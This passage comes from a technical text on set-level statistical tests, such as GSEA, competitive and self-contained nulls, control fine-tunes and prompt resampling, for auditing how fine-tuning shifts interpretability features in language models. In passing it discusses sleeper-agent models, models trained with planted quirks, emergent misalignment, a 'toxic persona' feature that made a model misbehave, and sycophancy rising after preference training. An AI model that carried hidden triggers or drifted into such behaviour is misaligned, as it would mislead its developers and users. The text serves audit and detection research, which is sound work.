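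GSEA shuffles the samples' group labels 1,000 times and recomputes every score. The p-value is the share of shuffled scores at least as extreme as the real one, and the normalized enrichment score is the real score divided by the average shuffled score. Both calculations use only shuffled scores with the same sign as the real one, because many more genes may be linked to one group than to the other. GSEA then estimates the false discovery rate by comparing how often real and shuffled normalized scores pass a given value. The procedure mixes two null hypotheses, because the score compares genes in the set with genes outside it, while the shuffling tests whether genes are linked to the sample groups.

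### The members behind a score

The leading-edge subset consists of the members that produce the score, which for a positive score are those at or before the peak. In the table, this subset includes all three members of the set. In the version with a member at rank 7, it includes only the features at ranks 1 and 3. For a set of 200 features, an analyst can use the subset to decide which labels and example texts to read first.

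Comparing leading edges can also show that several findings reflect the same change. Subramanian and colleagues compared 33 cancer cell lines with a mutated p53 gene to 17 with a normal one. One signaling pathway was significantly higher in the mutated lines, and two others narrowly missed the threshold. The three leading edges contained 16, 11 and 13 genes, and all three shared the same four genes. Those four belong to one smaller pathway, which is probably what had changed.

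Even a random set has a leading edge, so a leading-edge subset needs independent support. Testing it on the same data would be circular because its genes were selected for having changed in those data. Mootha and colleagues looked for support in a separate collection of mouse tissues, where about two-thirds of the oxidative phosphorylation genes rise and fall together. In the diabetes data, these co-regulated genes had p = 0.001 and the rest of the pathway had p = 0.226. They still called these p-values nominal because they had singled out the co-regulated genes after seeing the result for the whole pathway.

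Sets may also hold up better than single genes when another laboratory repeats a study. Subramanian and colleagues compared two studies of survival in lung cancer, with 62 and 86 patients. Neither study found a significant gene, and their lists of the 100 genes most closely linked to poor survival had only 12 in common. GSEA found eight significant sets in the first study and eleven in the second, and five of the eight matched or resembled sets from the second study. But the threshold was a lenient false discovery rate of 25%, and the researchers used their own judgment to decide which sets were similar. To run a comparable check on a language model, researchers could repeat the fine-tuning and see whether the same feature sets score highly.

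### Simpler scores for diffuse and concentrated changes

Instead of using a running sum, an analyst could score a set by its average difference, average rank, average squared difference or largest difference. Each score suits a different kind of change. The table compares them on three invented sets of 100 independent features in a much larger, unchanged dictionary. To make the scores comparable, it converts the typical p-value from each into a z-score, where 3 again means a probability of about 0.1%.

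| Score | All 100 up by 0.3 | 4 up by 5, the rest unchanged | 50 up by 1, 50 down by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | **3.0** | 2.0 | 0 |
| Mean rank | 2.9 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Mean of squares | 0.7 | **5.6** | **5.6** |
| Largest member | 0.3 | 5.1 | 1.6 |

The mean is best for a diffuse change in one direction. The mean rank does nearly as well and is less affected by a single outlier, but for the same reason it misses a change carried by four features. Squaring makes large differences count for more and removes the sign, which helps in the last two cases but loses most of the evidence in the first. The largest member is useful only when a few features carry the change, and an analyst could then find them without using sets.

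*On testing the significance of sets of genes* (Efron and Tibshirani, 2007) proposes a compromise called maxmean. It adds up the positive and negative differences in a set separately, divides both totals by the size of the whole set, and keeps the larger in absolute value. In a set with 99 differences of −0.5 and one of 10, the positive side comes to 0.1 and the negative side to 0.495, so the single extreme value does not decide the result.

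They tested maxmean on simulated sets of 20 genes. When all 20 genes rose slightly, the average p-value was 0.012 for maxmean, 0.014 for the mean and 0.032 for the GSEA score. When only five rose, by a larger amount, maxmean averaged 0.014 and the other two about 0.07. When half rose and half fell, maxmean averaged 0.018, the GSEA score 0.233 and the mean 0.587. The mean of absolute values did best here, at 0.0005, but averaged 0.133 when all the genes rose. Each average comes from only 20 simulations, so small differences mean little, but maxmean was the only score that did well in every case.

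*Bayesian Gene Set Analysis* (Shahbaba, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2010) points out that maxmean ignores the weaker direction. In its example, two sets of 100 genes each have 50 genes at −2. The other 50 are at zero in the first set and at 1.5 in the second. Maxmean gives both sets a score of 1, although twice as many genes changed in the second. The mean of squares would be 2.0 for the first set and 3.1 for the second.

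The broadest comparison is by Ackermann and Strimmer (2009), in *A general modular framework for gene set enrichment analysis*. They tried 261 combinations of gene measure, transformation, set score and significance test on simulated data with 600 genes and 20 samples. Swapping one gene measure for another changed little, but squaring the measure changed a great deal. The table shows how often the mean found three kinds of set, each with 20 uncorrelated genes:

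| Set | Mean of t-statistics | Mean of squared t-statistics |
|---|---|---|
| All genes up | 100% | 90% |
| Half up, half unchanged | 95% | 34% |
| Half up, half down | 1% | 99% |

The genes in the last set shifted a third more than those in the other two, so only results in the same row can be compared fairly. Squaring does little harm if the whole set changes, but a lot if only half of it changes and the shifts are modest.

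Ackermann and Strimmer also compared set scores, and the GSEA score did worst overall. When all genes in the set were up, it detected the set 65% of the time, against 92% for the mean. They used squared measures and random gene sets, while GSEA normally uses signed measures and shuffled group labels, so the comparison tests the formula rather than the full method. It is also uninformative about maxmean, because squares are never negative, which makes maxmean the same formula as the mean. This explains why the two scores gave almost identical results.

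Researchers do not yet know which kind of change is typical of fine-tuning, because crosscoders and frozen autoencoders have given different results. An analyst can reasonably use the mean for changes in one direction and the mean of squares for everything else, but running both counts as two tests. *GSA-PCA* cites work by Irizarry and colleagues in which a similar pair of simple tests outperformed GSEA.

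### What the direction of a change means

Suppose a set contains 40 features about refusing requests. After fine-tuning, 20 features for blunt refusals are up by 1.4 standard errors each, and 20 for apologetic refusals are down by the same amount. The mean change is zero, so a test based on it would show no change in refusal. The mean of the squared changes is about twice what we would expect if fine-tuning had no effect, which would happen by chance in only about 2 of 10,000 sets. The model may refuse as often as before but in a different tone, which a developer would probably want to know.

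A squared score shows only that something in the set moved, so the analyst should also report how many features rose and how many fell. Narrower sets would work even better. If the analyst had put blunt and apologetic refusals in separate sets in advance, one set would have a combined z-score of about +4.5 and the other about -4.5, which would be easy to interpret.

Features can also move in opposite directions for uninteresting reasons. If a dictionary has two near-duplicate features for apologies, a small shift in the activations may make one fire in place of the other. Some dictionaries activate exactly $k$ features on every token, so changes in frequency must add up to zero, and some features must fire less often whenever others fire more often.

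In other sets, opposite movements point to the same change in behavior. A set about honesty might include one feature for admitting mistakes and another for covering them up. A rise in the first and a fall in the second would both suggest a more honest model, but they would cancel in the mean. To prevent this, an analyst can have a language model use only the labels to mark each feature as for or against the behavior, then reverse the sign of the difference for each feature marked against. As with the sets themselves, the marking has to happen before anyone looks at the differences.

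Even a rise shared by the whole set can have more than one cause. Features for refusal may rise because the model turns down more requests, or because it talks more about refusing, for example after training on a company's rules for when staff should decline a refund. Running the same answers through both models would not show which, since the model can both refuse and discuss refusals in what it writes. Telling them apart requires reading the passages where the features fire or counting how many requests each model refuses.

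## Choosing the null hypothesis: more change than elsewhere, or any change at all

A set's score is evidence only when an analyst compares it with something. In the example of blunt and apologetic refusals, we compared the score with what we would see if fine-tuning had no effect, which tests whether the set changed at all. Over-representation analysis instead compares a set with the rest of the dictionary, which tests whether it changed more than other features did. The two tests can give opposite results for the same set.

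### Two nulls and one set

Goeman and Bühlmann state both null hypotheses for a gene set $G$, where $G^c$ is all the other measured genes. The competitive null is that genes in $G$ are "at most as often differentially expressed" as genes in $G^c$. The self-contained null is "No genes in $G$ are differentially expressed." Both refer to genes that truly changed, not genes with a significant test result. The self-contained null implies the competitive null, because a set in which nothing changed cannot have changed more than the rest, but the competitive null can be true even when some genes in $G$ changed.

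The hypergeometric calculation tests the competitive null. For the self-contained null, Goeman and Bühlmann build a counterpart that ignores everything outside the set. It counts the members whose own p-values fall below a cut-off $\alpha$. If none of the $m$ members changed and they are independent, the probability of finding $k$ or more is

$$p=\sum_{j=k}^{m}\binom{m}{j}\alpha^{j}(1-\alpha)^{m-j}$$

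Suppose 20 of a set's 100 features reach p < 0.05, and the background contains 11,900 other features. The table shows the results of both tests after a light and a heavy fine-tuning, using invented numbers.

| Fine-tuning | Changed in the set | Changed elsewhere | Self-contained $p$ | Competitive $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 20 of 100 | 714 of 11,900 (6%) | 0.0000001 | 0.000002 |
| Heavy | 20 of 100 | 3,570 of 11,900 (30%) | 0.0000001 | 0.99 |

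The evidence about the set itself is the same in both rows. At least one of its features almost certainly changed, since chance would produce only about five small p-values. But after the heavy fine-tuning, the set changed less than the rest of the dictionary, so the competitive test is not significant.

### The case for testing each set on its own

Goeman and Bühlmann recommend self-contained tests, partly because the result has a clear meaning that does not depend on other genes. Such tests also have more power. In the example, 10 changed features out of 100 would be enough for a self-contained p-value below 0.05, whereas the competitive test would need 39 after the heavy fine-tuning. Mubeen and colleagues cite a comparison by Rahmatallah and colleagues in which self-contained methods were more sensitive, even with few samples.

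Self-contained tests also agree with tests of single genes. A set with only one member is significant under the binomial test exactly when that member's own p-value is below $\alpha$. In a competitive test, by contrast, if 30% of the background is on the list of changed features, a set consisting of one listed feature has a p-value of 0.30, however strong the evidence that this feature changed. A competitive test also cannot be applied to the set of all genes, because no genes are left to compare it with. A self-contained test of that set is a useful check on whether the experiment detected any change.

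The other objection to competitive tests is that they put gene sets in a "zero-sum game", a phrase Goeman and Bühlmann borrow from Allison and colleagues. *Self-Contained Statistical Analysis of Gene Sets* notes that a set's success depends on the number and nature of the genes outside it. *Gene Set Analysis* describes an example by Damian and Gorfine in which three sets, with 100, 500 and 400 genes, make up the whole ranked list in that order, and only the smallest has truly changed. The original GSEA formula of 2003 gives them scores of 300, 400 and 0. The second set scores highest although it did not change, because it is large and happens to rank above the third.

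### The case for comparing sets

One argument for competitive tests is that researchers often want to know whether the genes in a set changed more than other genes. Goeman and Bühlmann concede that self-contained tests can be too powerful when many genes have changed, and that the self-contained null may be false for every set when cancer is compared with normal tissue. Rejecting it for every set would then be correct, but the biologist would be left with as long a list as before.

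They answer that much of this excess power comes from assuming that genes are independent, as the binomial formula does. Dropping the assumption makes p-values larger, and they recommend methods that don't make it. They add that competitive tests usually make the same assumption, a problem that concerns what the p-value treats as a fresh sample. But dropping the assumption cannot help if most sets really did change, and how often that happens is an empirical question.

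### Ten methods on the same data

Geistlinger, Csaba and colleagues (2020), in *Toward a gold standard for benchmarking gene set enrichment analysis*, compared six competitive and four self-contained methods. They assembled 42 chip datasets and 33 RNA sequencing datasets, covering 42 diseases in total. Of the RNA sequencing datasets, they analyzed only those for the 15 cancers with enough samples of neighboring normal tissue. They tested 323 KEGG pathways and 4,631 Gene Ontology sets at a false discovery rate of 5%.

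On the same data, two self-contained methods, GlobalTest and SAM-GS, frequently called every gene set significant, while four competitive methods, including GSEA, frequently called none significant. A biologist's conclusion could therefore depend on the choice of software.

To check the methods, Geistlinger and colleagues took data on two types of leukemia and shuffled the diagnoses 1,000 times. Shuffling removes any real link between genes and diagnosis, so about 5% of sets should reach p < 0.05, and on average they did. In some shuffles, though, the self-contained methods found far more, probably because many sets move together when a shuffle happens to separate patients who differ in some other way. A method can therefore have an average error rate of 5% and still produce hundreds of false positives in a single study.

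The team then restored the true diagnoses and tested randomly chosen sets of genes. Under GlobalTest and SAM-GS, every random set of more than 50 genes was significant. This follows from the self-contained null, which says that no gene in the set changed. If 10% of all genes changed, a random set of 50 has only about a 0.5% chance of containing no changed gene, so rejecting the null is nearly always right. In the cancer data, between 34% and 79% of genes differed significantly from normal tissue. Most of the excess significant results are therefore correct, but few researchers studying a tumor would ask only whether a set contains any changed gene.

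The competitive methods had the opposite problem. Before correction for multiple testing, they gave p < 0.05 to about 5–15% of sets in every dataset. Geistlinger and colleagues suggest relaxing or skipping the correction when looking for candidates for further study. That is reasonable for ranking, but chance alone would produce the lower end of this range, since 5% of 4,631 sets is about 230 false positives.

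They also checked which methods ranked disease-related sets near the top, using a database that scores genes for their relevance to each disease. Competitive methods did better ($p\approx2\times10^{-19}$), and simple over-representation analysis did about as well as the best of them. Part of the gap may come from how the rankings were scored. A set's weight is one minus the share of sets with a result at least as extreme, so if a method gives 90% of sets the same lowest p-value, each of those sets gets a weight of 0.1. A random ranking without ties would give an average weight of about 0.5. Methods that call nearly every set significant can therefore score lower simply because of ties.

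Mubeen and colleagues cite two comparisons that partly disagree with these results. In one, GlobalTest found fewer significant sets than competitive methods did. In the other, neither self-contained nor competitive methods were clearly better at ranking the relevant pathway. They suggest that set sizes and the share of changed genes may explain the differences. GlobalTest also does poorly when only a few members of a set have changed, so a test with a self-contained null can still miss some kinds of change.

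### Why GSEA fits neither description

Geistlinger and colleagues classify GSEA as competitive because of its running sum, but shuffling the labels to get its p-value breaks the link between disease and every gene, inside or outside the set. Goeman and Bühlmann call the hypothesis behind such shuffling the complete null, which is that no gene differs between the groups. Shuffling guarantees the error rate only when this hypothesis is true, so if some genes changed, the error rate for the competitive null is unclear.

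Suppose that fine-tuning clearly raises 6,000 of 12,000 features and leaves the other 6,000 unchanged, and that a set consists of 100 of the unchanged features. All its members rank in the lower half of the list, so the running sum falls to about −0.5 before it reaches any of them. A set scattered at random through the list would typically score about 0.09 in either direction. GSEA could therefore easily report a significant decrease in this set, although nothing in it changed and both the competitive and the self-contained null are true.

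The original version of GSEA compares the best real score with the best shuffled scores. According to *Gene Set Analysis*, this tests the null hypothesis that "no gene set is associated with the class distinction." Strictly, then, the p-value of 0.029 in the diabetes study supports a link between diabetes and at least one of the 149 sets, but doesn't show which. Goeman and Bühlmann suspect that the mixture of nulls also reduces GSEA's power, which would explain why its user guide recommended a false discovery rate as lenient as 25%.

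### Bounding the share that changed

Ebrahimpoor, Spitali and colleagues (2020), in *Simultaneous enrichment analysis of all possible gene-sets*, put both nulls in one framework. The description of their software, *rSEA2.1.2 package* (2024), defines the unified null as the share of "true features" in a set, meaning those that really changed, not exceeding some threshold. This is the self-contained null when the threshold is zero, and a competitive null when the threshold is the share that changed elsewhere. An analyst can also set the threshold at a share that would matter in practice, such as a quarter of the set.

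The method starts from one p-value per feature and combines two older ideas. The Simes test checks whether anything changed in a group of $m$ features. It sorts their p-values from smallest to largest and rejects the group's null if, for any $i$,

$$p_{(i)}\le \frac{i\,\alpha}{m}$$

Closed testing then makes the requirement stricter: a group counts as rejected only if the Simes test also rejects every larger group that contains it. The number of features in a set $S$ that changed is then at least

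$$d(S)=|S|-\max\{|U|:U\subseteq S,\ U\text{ not rejected}\}$$

Suppose a dictionary has four features with p-values of 0.005, 0.012, 0.03 and 0.6, and a set contains the first three. With $\alpha=0.05$, the Simes test rejects every group that contains the first or second feature. It also rejects the third feature on its own, but not the group of the third and fourth, because 0.03 is above 0.025 and 0.6 is above 0.05. Closed testing rejects a group only if the Simes test rejects every group containing it, so the largest part of the set it does not reject is the third feature alone. This gives $d(S)=3-1=2$, so with 95% confidence, at least two-thirds of the set changed.

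The confidence level covers all possible sets at once, so analysts don't have to fix their sets in advance. One who notices an interesting cluster among the changed features can compute its bound, and the bound remains valid. The method has low power for diffuse changes, because the Simes test needs at least a few very small p-values. If fine-tuning had raised 100 features by 0.3 standard errors each, the bound would usually be zero, although the pooled mean would detect the shift. The Simes test also requires valid per-feature p-values and features that are independent or positively related in a suitable way.

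### What each null means for a fine-tuned model

Fine-tuning usually adjusts most of a model's weights, and Chopra found that feature activities diverged considerably even where the activation vectors looked stable. The self-contained null, that no feature in the set changed, is therefore false for almost any set of reasonable size. In the study of emergent misalignment that used a frozen autoencoder, the lowest share of features shifted by fine-tuning was 7%. Even at that rate, a random set of 50 features would include at least one shifted feature 97% of the time.

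Someone comparing models can easily keep adding prompts until every set is significant, so a significant self-contained result means little without an estimate of how large the change is. Geistlinger and colleagues recommend reporting the share of changed genes in the whole dataset alongside any self-contained result, and the same advice applies to features.

The competitive null is more informative about what distinguishes one fine-tuning from another, but testing against it can miss broad shifts and small but dangerous changes. If a model becomes more agreeable on every subject, and features for agreement are spread over many sets, each set may rise by about the same amount and none will stand out. A dangerous change can also be as small as one feature. OpenAI's "toxic persona" was a single feature, and steering with it was enough to make a model misbehave. If it were in a set with 99 unchanged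 features, a competitive test would not flag the set.

For a known danger, an analyst can list a few features to watch in advance and test each one separately against the smallest change that would be worrying. That threshold is hard to choose because nobody knows how much a refusal feature, for example, changes during harmless training. An analyst could measure this by fine-tuning a model on harmless data.

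### Using a control fine-tune

A control fine-tune starts from the same base model and goes through similar training that lacks the behavior of interest. The null hypothesis is then that the set changed no more than it did in the control. With $\mu_i$ for the mean activation of feature $i$, the average excess change in a set $S$ is

$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\left[(\mu_i^{\text{ft}}-\mu_i^{\text{base}})-(\mu_i^{\text{control}}-\mu_i^{\text{base}})\right]=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\left(\mu_i^{\text{ft}}-\mu_i^{\text{control}}\right)$$

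The base model cancels out, so the analyst can compare the two fine-tuned models directly. The base model still helps interpret the result, because an excess of 3 can mean either that the fine-tuning raised the set or that the control lowered it.

Suppose a developer trains one model on reckless financial advice and a control on ordinary conversations. The average changes, in arbitrary units, are:

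| Set | Reckless advice | Control | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat layout | 8 | 7.5 | 0.5 |
| Financial risk | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Apologies | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Whole dictionary | 3 | 3 | 0 |

With enough prompts, a self-contained test would detect a change in every row. A competitive test would flag chat layout, which rose by much more than the dictionary's average, but not financial risk, which rose by exactly the average. Only the comparison with the control shows that financial risk is what the reckless advice changed.

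In the sleeper-agent study, the candidate features looked enriched for the hidden behavior when compared with a random sample. But the enrichment was even higher when an ordinary model replaced the sleeper agent, so comparing against that control changes the conclusion.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tried both kinds of reference model. They trained 61 small models, each with one of three quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. In "ancestor" comparisons, the reference was a checkpoint from before the last stage of ordinary training. In "sibling" comparisons, it was a model that had completed that stage without the quirk. The sibling is the closest match for quirky models that differed from it only in some of the training examples used at that stage.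 For models that acquired the quirk in an extra round of training after that stage, the sibling controls for the ordinary stage but not for the extra round.

The choice of reference often made little difference to two of the team's techniques, steering and activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations). It made a large difference to the logit lens, which translates activations into the tokens they promote. The team found little valid signal in sparse autoencoders and left them out of the main results, so this work doesn't show how much the reference would matter for feature sets.

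Their main finding was that models showing a quirk equally often differed greatly in how easily the techniques could detect it, depending on how the models had been trained. Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in models trained on it directly, but 16.3% in models that learned it by imitating another model's answers. A control trained by a different method could therefore differ from the model under study for reasons unrelated to the behavior, so the training method, the number of examples and their format should all match.

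What the comparison tests then depends on the control's training data. A control trained on ordinary conversations removes the changes that any similar fine-tuning would cause. A control trained on sound financial advice would also remove changes related to finance, leaving mainly those related to recklessness. Neither can reveal harm that the control shares. *Predictive Data Debugging*, a post by the interpretability company Goodfire, reports that training on two widely used sets of ordinary preference data made models more likely to answer harmful requests. If a developer used such data for the control, the comparison would subtract some of the damage that an audit should find.

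A control also adds noise. If two training runs vary independently and by equal amounts, the difference between them varies about 1.4 times as much as either run alone, so small effects are harder to detect.

### Competitive reasoning in a preference-data viewer

Goodfire's researchers already use competitive reasoning for a related task, predicting what training will change. In preference data, each prompt comes with a chosen and a rejected response, and direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model to favor the chosen one. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues analyzed about 260,000 such pairs from Dolci, an open dataset, in *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026). They grouped a sparse autoencoder's features into 814 clusters of features that tend to fire together, and the pairs into 512 clusters with similar response topics.

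They formed the topic clusters from the activity in both responses added together, so that the clusters would not already encode which response people preferred. For each pair, they then took the share of a cluster's features that fire above a threshold only in the chosen response and subtracted the share that do so only in the rejected one. The score for a topic $k$ and a feature cluster $m$ is the average of this difference $u_m$ inside the topic, minus the average outside it:

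$$\Delta_{k,m}=\bar u_m^{\text{inside }k}-\bar u_m^{\text{outside }k}$$

Bhalla and colleagues compare with the outside rather than with zero because chosen responses may be generally longer, in which case most features will fire more often in them, whatever the topic. A comparison with zero would then make nearly every feature cluster seem to matter in nearly every topic, just as nearly every gene set in a tumor is significant under a self-contained test. They also split the pairs into two halves and by default show only results with the same sign in both.

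The default ranking in Goodfire's online viewer also subtracts the averages for the topic and the feature cluster, then ranks what is left. Suppose that refusal features have an average difference of −0.10 across all topics and −0.12 on medical questions, while praise features average zero overall but 0.08 on physics questions. If both topics average zero across features, refusal on medical questions scores −0.02 and praise on physics questions scores 0.08. Praise ranks higher, even though the data discourage refusals across topics and by a larger amount.

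This is the right order for finding unexpected changes confined to certain kinds of prompt. Goodfire tested a model trained on Dolci and found about as much sycophancy overall as before training. Sycophancy had increased only on prompts with nonsensical or pseudo-profound physics, which the trained model praised, so an overall average would have missed the change. But a developer who wants to know whether the data weaken refusals in general would do better to use the viewer's other ranking, by raw difference.

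Broad effects are also easier to predict. Bhalla and colleagues compared their predictions with how features changed in the model's answers after training. The predictions explained about 90% of the variation when the analysis started from response features, and 58% when it started from particular kinds of prompt. The researchers attribute the gap partly to the fact that a prompt cluster often makes up only about 0.1% of the data. Subtracting the averages therefore removes a part of the signal that may be large and reliable.

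### Matching the null to the question

A developer checking for a specific danger needs a different null hypothesis from a researcher describing what is distinctive about a model. Analysts need to choose the null before they see the results, because trying several and reporting the one that gives a significant result creates the same problem as trying several cut-offs.

| Question | Null hypothesis | Compare the set with | Also report |
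|---|---|---|---|
| Did anything in this set change? | Self-contained | No change | Size of the change and number of prompts |
| Did it change more than other sets? | Competitive | The rest of the background | Average change across the background |
| Did a substantial part of it change? | Unified, with a chosen threshold | That share of the set | Lower bound on the share |
| Did this training change it more than similar training would? | No excess over the control | The same set in a control fine-tune | How the control was trained, and its own changes |
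| Did it change more on one kind of prompt? | No difference between kinds of prompt | The same set on other prompts | The set's average change over all prompts |

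## Choosing what to resample: features, prompts or training runs

To turn a set's score into a p-value, an analyst needs a null hypothesis and also has to decide what would vary if the study were repeated, whether the features, the prompts or the training run. The choice of what varies can change the p-value by several orders of magnitude, and it determines what a significant result is evidence of.

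### Imaginary repetitions

A p-value is defined in terms of hypothetical repetitions of an experiment. If the null hypothesis is true, at most 5% of them would give p < 0.05. In an ordinary medical experiment, repetition means recruiting new patients and measuring the same genes, which Goeman and Bühlmann call subject sampling. A significant result gives some confidence that a new group of patients would show the same difference.

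The over-representation test reverses these roles. It treats genes as draws from an urn, so repeating the study would mean measuring new genes in the same patients. This is called gene sampling. A significant result gives confidence that other genes with the same function would behave similarly in these patients, but it gives no information about other patients. A study of 10,000 genes in 20 patients has a sample size of 10,000 under gene sampling, compared with 20 under subject sampling.

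In 2004, Breitling and colleagues claimed that their variant of the over-representation test, which relies on gene sampling, could give "statistically meaningful results without any experimental replication", even from a single chip that compares two samples. Goeman and Bühlmann reply that this holds only under the urn model, which samples genes rather than subjects. A tiny p-value would show that the set's genes tend to have large changes in this pair of subjects, but the next pair might be quite different. They add that a single gene is a set of one, so the claim would also allow tests of single genes without replication, which is "against all common sense". In any list of 10,000 genes, the top gene would get p = 0.0001.

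Comparing a base model with one fine-tuned version has the same design as that single-chip experiment. If an analyst shuffles features to get a p-value, a significant result can show that the changes in this pair of models are concentrated in a set, but not that the same training would produce them again.

### Genes that move together

Gene sampling also assumes that genes are independent, but genes with related functions usually aren't. Goeman and Bühlmann simulated the consequences using datasets of 10,000 genes and 20 subjects, split into two groups of ten. No gene truly differed between the groups. The genes formed 100 sets of 100, with correlation only within sets. They counted a gene as changed if its t-test gave p < 0.05, then applied the hypergeometric test to every set. They simulated 5,000 datasets, or 500,000 sets, at each level of correlation. The table gives the share of sets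 that were falsely significant.

| Stated correlation | At p < 0.05 | At p < 0.001 | At p < 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.032 | 0.00058 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.058 | 0.0070 | 0.00058 |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.049 | 0.018 |
| 0.7 | 0.15 | 0.097 | 0.058 |
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

At a correlation of 0.5, a result that should occur once in a million sets occurred about once in 55. If one group happens to have high values of one gene, it tends to have high values of the correlated genes too, so many genes pass the cut-off together. At a correlation of 1, either all 100 genes pass or none do, and 5% of sets get a p-value of practically zero. The error is proportionally largest for very small p-values, which are the ones that survive a correction for many tests.

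The problem is probably worse than the table suggests. For a correlation of 0.3, a direct calculation gives a rate of about 0.06 at p < 0.001, while the table lists 0.0070. The published rates fit well if the simulated correlations were the squares of the stated ones (0.09 instead of 0.3, and 0.25 instead of 0.5). This would happen if the simulation gave the shared component of a set's genes a weight of $\rho$ instead of the $\sqrt\rho$ needed for a correlation of $\rho$.

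One remedy is to shuffle the subjects' group labels and recompute the overlap each time. This preserves the correlations because each subject's measurements stay together. The original GSEA works this way. *Pre-ranked GSEA is hugely anticonservative but can be fixed* (Abeysekera and Smyth, 2026) reports that most users have moved to a faster version that takes a ranked list and shuffles genes. The paper describes that version's p-values as "spectacularly anti-conservative", meaning far too small. An analyst with a finished list of feature differences could easily make the same mistake, because the pre-ranked version accepts any list.

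Shuffling labels requires enough subjects. With four in each group, there are only 70 ways to assign the labels, so a one-sided p-value can't fall below 0.014. Shuffling labels also changes the null hypothesis, as explained in the discussion of GSEA.

### Correcting the score for correlation

Wu and Smyth (2012), in *Camera*, offer another remedy, which keeps the comparison between a set and the other genes. Their method, CAMERA, estimates how strongly a set's genes are correlated and widens the margin of error to match. For $m$ scores that each have variance 1 and an average pairwise correlation $r$, the variance of the sum is

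$$m+m(m-1)r=m\,\bigl[1+(m-1)r\bigr]$$

The factor in brackets, the variance inflation factor (VIF), is the amount by which correlation multiplies the variance. For 100 features with an average correlation of 0.05, it is $1+99\times0.05=5.95$. The pooled score of 3 from the earlier example of 100 slightly raised features falls to $3/\sqrt{5.95}\approx1.2$. Chance would produce a score of at least 1.2 about 11% of the time, compared with 0.1% for a score of 3. The 100 features contain as much information as about 17 independent ones. At this correlation, a set of any size contains no more information than 20 independent features.

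CAMERA uses the factor in a test that compares the average score in the set with the average outside it. *A comparative study of topology-based pathway enrichment analysis methods* gives the formula, which for $N$ genes is

$$T=\frac{\bar z_{\text{in}}-\bar z_{\text{out}}}{s\,\sqrt{\dfrac{\text{VIF}}{m}+\dfrac{1}{N-m}}}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the gene scores within the two groups.

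Wu and Smyth tested CAMERA on simulated data with two groups of four samples, no real changes, and one set of 100 genes correlated at 0.05. At a nominal 1% significance level, four existing tests based on averages or ranks gave false positives 24–28% of the time, and CAMERA did so 0.9% of the time. Counting the genes that pass a two-sided cut-off is less sensitive to weak correlation, because two genes correlated at 0.05 are only slightly more likely than independent genes to both pass a cut-off of p < 0.05. Correlation multiplies the variance of such a count by about 1.1. The average is therefore better at finding diffuse changes but more vulnerable to correlation.

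Correlations of this size are common. After removing the effects of the experimental conditions, Wu and Smyth found positive average correlations in 96% of gene sets in breast tumors and 86% in cells from three people. Even in sorted cells from genetically identical mice, nearly half the sets had a variance factor significantly above 1.

### What the correction costs

Critics object that correcting for correlation makes real changes too hard to find. *Recurrent functional misinterpretation of RNA-seq data caused by sample-specific gene length bias* applied CAMERA to seven datasets in which a test that assumes independence had detected both a true and a false gene set. CAMERA eliminated the false set in all seven but missed the true one in two.

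Part of the loss of power is unavoidable, because power that comes from treating correlated genes as independent is not real. Estimating the correlation from few samples reduces power further. When Wu and Smyth simulated independent genes that all rose slightly, the uncorrected tests detected the set about 72% of the time. CAMERA detected it 70% of the time with 22 extra samples for estimating the correlation, and 59% without them.

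In 2016, the developers of limma, the software package that includes CAMERA, stopped estimating the correlation by default and fixed it at 0.01 for every set. RDocumentation's *limma (version 3.28.14)* explains that estimating the correlation controls errors rigorously but can lower the ranking of strongly co-regulated sets, which are often the ones that make biological sense. Geistlinger and colleagues describe the new default as a deliberate sacrifice of strict error control.

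The effect can be large. In *major camera change from limma 3.22 to 3.28?*, a post on the package's support forum, mski reported that the same data gave barely significant results in the old version and p-values below $10^{-16}$ in the new one. The variance factor had fallen from 7.12 to 1.85. At a correlation of 0.01, a factor of 1.85 implies a set of 86 genes, so the old correlation estimate must have been about 0.07. The developers replied that they knew the new default would not control the error rate and had accepted this to get better rankings. When mski shuffled the group labels, many of the same sets ranked at the top again. The reply was that this is expected, since a set whose genes move together is more likely to rank high by chance.

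Assuming a low fixed correlation is reasonable for deciding which sets to examine first, but not for claiming that a set changed. If the true correlation in a set of 100 is 0.05 and the analyst assumes 0.01, a test with a nominal false-positive rate of 1% will have an actual rate of about 14%. Estimating the correlation can also produce too many false positives. In simulations by Li, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *SCIA*, CAMERA's false-positive rate was 6.5% at a correlation of 0.3 and 38% at 0.9, compared with an intended rate of about 5%. Their sets had only five genes, so these results may not apply to larger sets.

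### Features, prompts and runs

For language models, shuffling features has the same weakness as shuffling genes, because features on related subjects fire on the same texts.

Resampling prompts avoids this problem. For each prompt $j$, let $D_j$ be the fine-tuned model's average activity in the set minus the base model's. If the two models did not differ systematically on such prompts, swapping their labels on any prompt would be as likely to give the observed data, and a swap only changes the sign of $D_j$. The analyst therefore flips each sign at random many times and recomputes the average:

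$$T^{*}=\frac{1}{P}\sum_{j=1}^{P}s_j D_j,\qquad s_j=\pm1$$

The p-value is the share of these averages at least as far from zero as the real one. If the difference is positive on all eight prompts, only one of the 256 sign patterns gives an average as high, so the one-sided p-value is about 0.004. All the features on a prompt swap together, which preserves their correlations. To test whether the set changed more than the rest of the dictionary, the analyst can subtract the average difference of the other features from each $D_j$ before flipping the signs.

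The unit of resampling has to be the whole prompt rather than individual tokens, because neighboring tokens are far from independent. If a researcher made 1,000 prompts from 20 templates, all the prompts from the same template should be swapped together, and the effective sample size is closer to 20.

This procedure tests only whether these two models differ on prompts like these. Even 100,000 prompts give 100,000 measurements of a single subject, the fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning involves chance, because the order of the examples is usually random, and so are the starting weights of any added parts. Finding out which changes the training recipe produces reliably therefore requires repeating the fine-tuning with new seeds. A claim about a type of data also requires new examples, because repeating the fine-tuning on the same examples doesn't show what a different sample would do.

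If $R$ runs are tested on the same $P$ prompts, the variance of a set's average change is roughly

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{R}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{prompt}}^2}{P}$$

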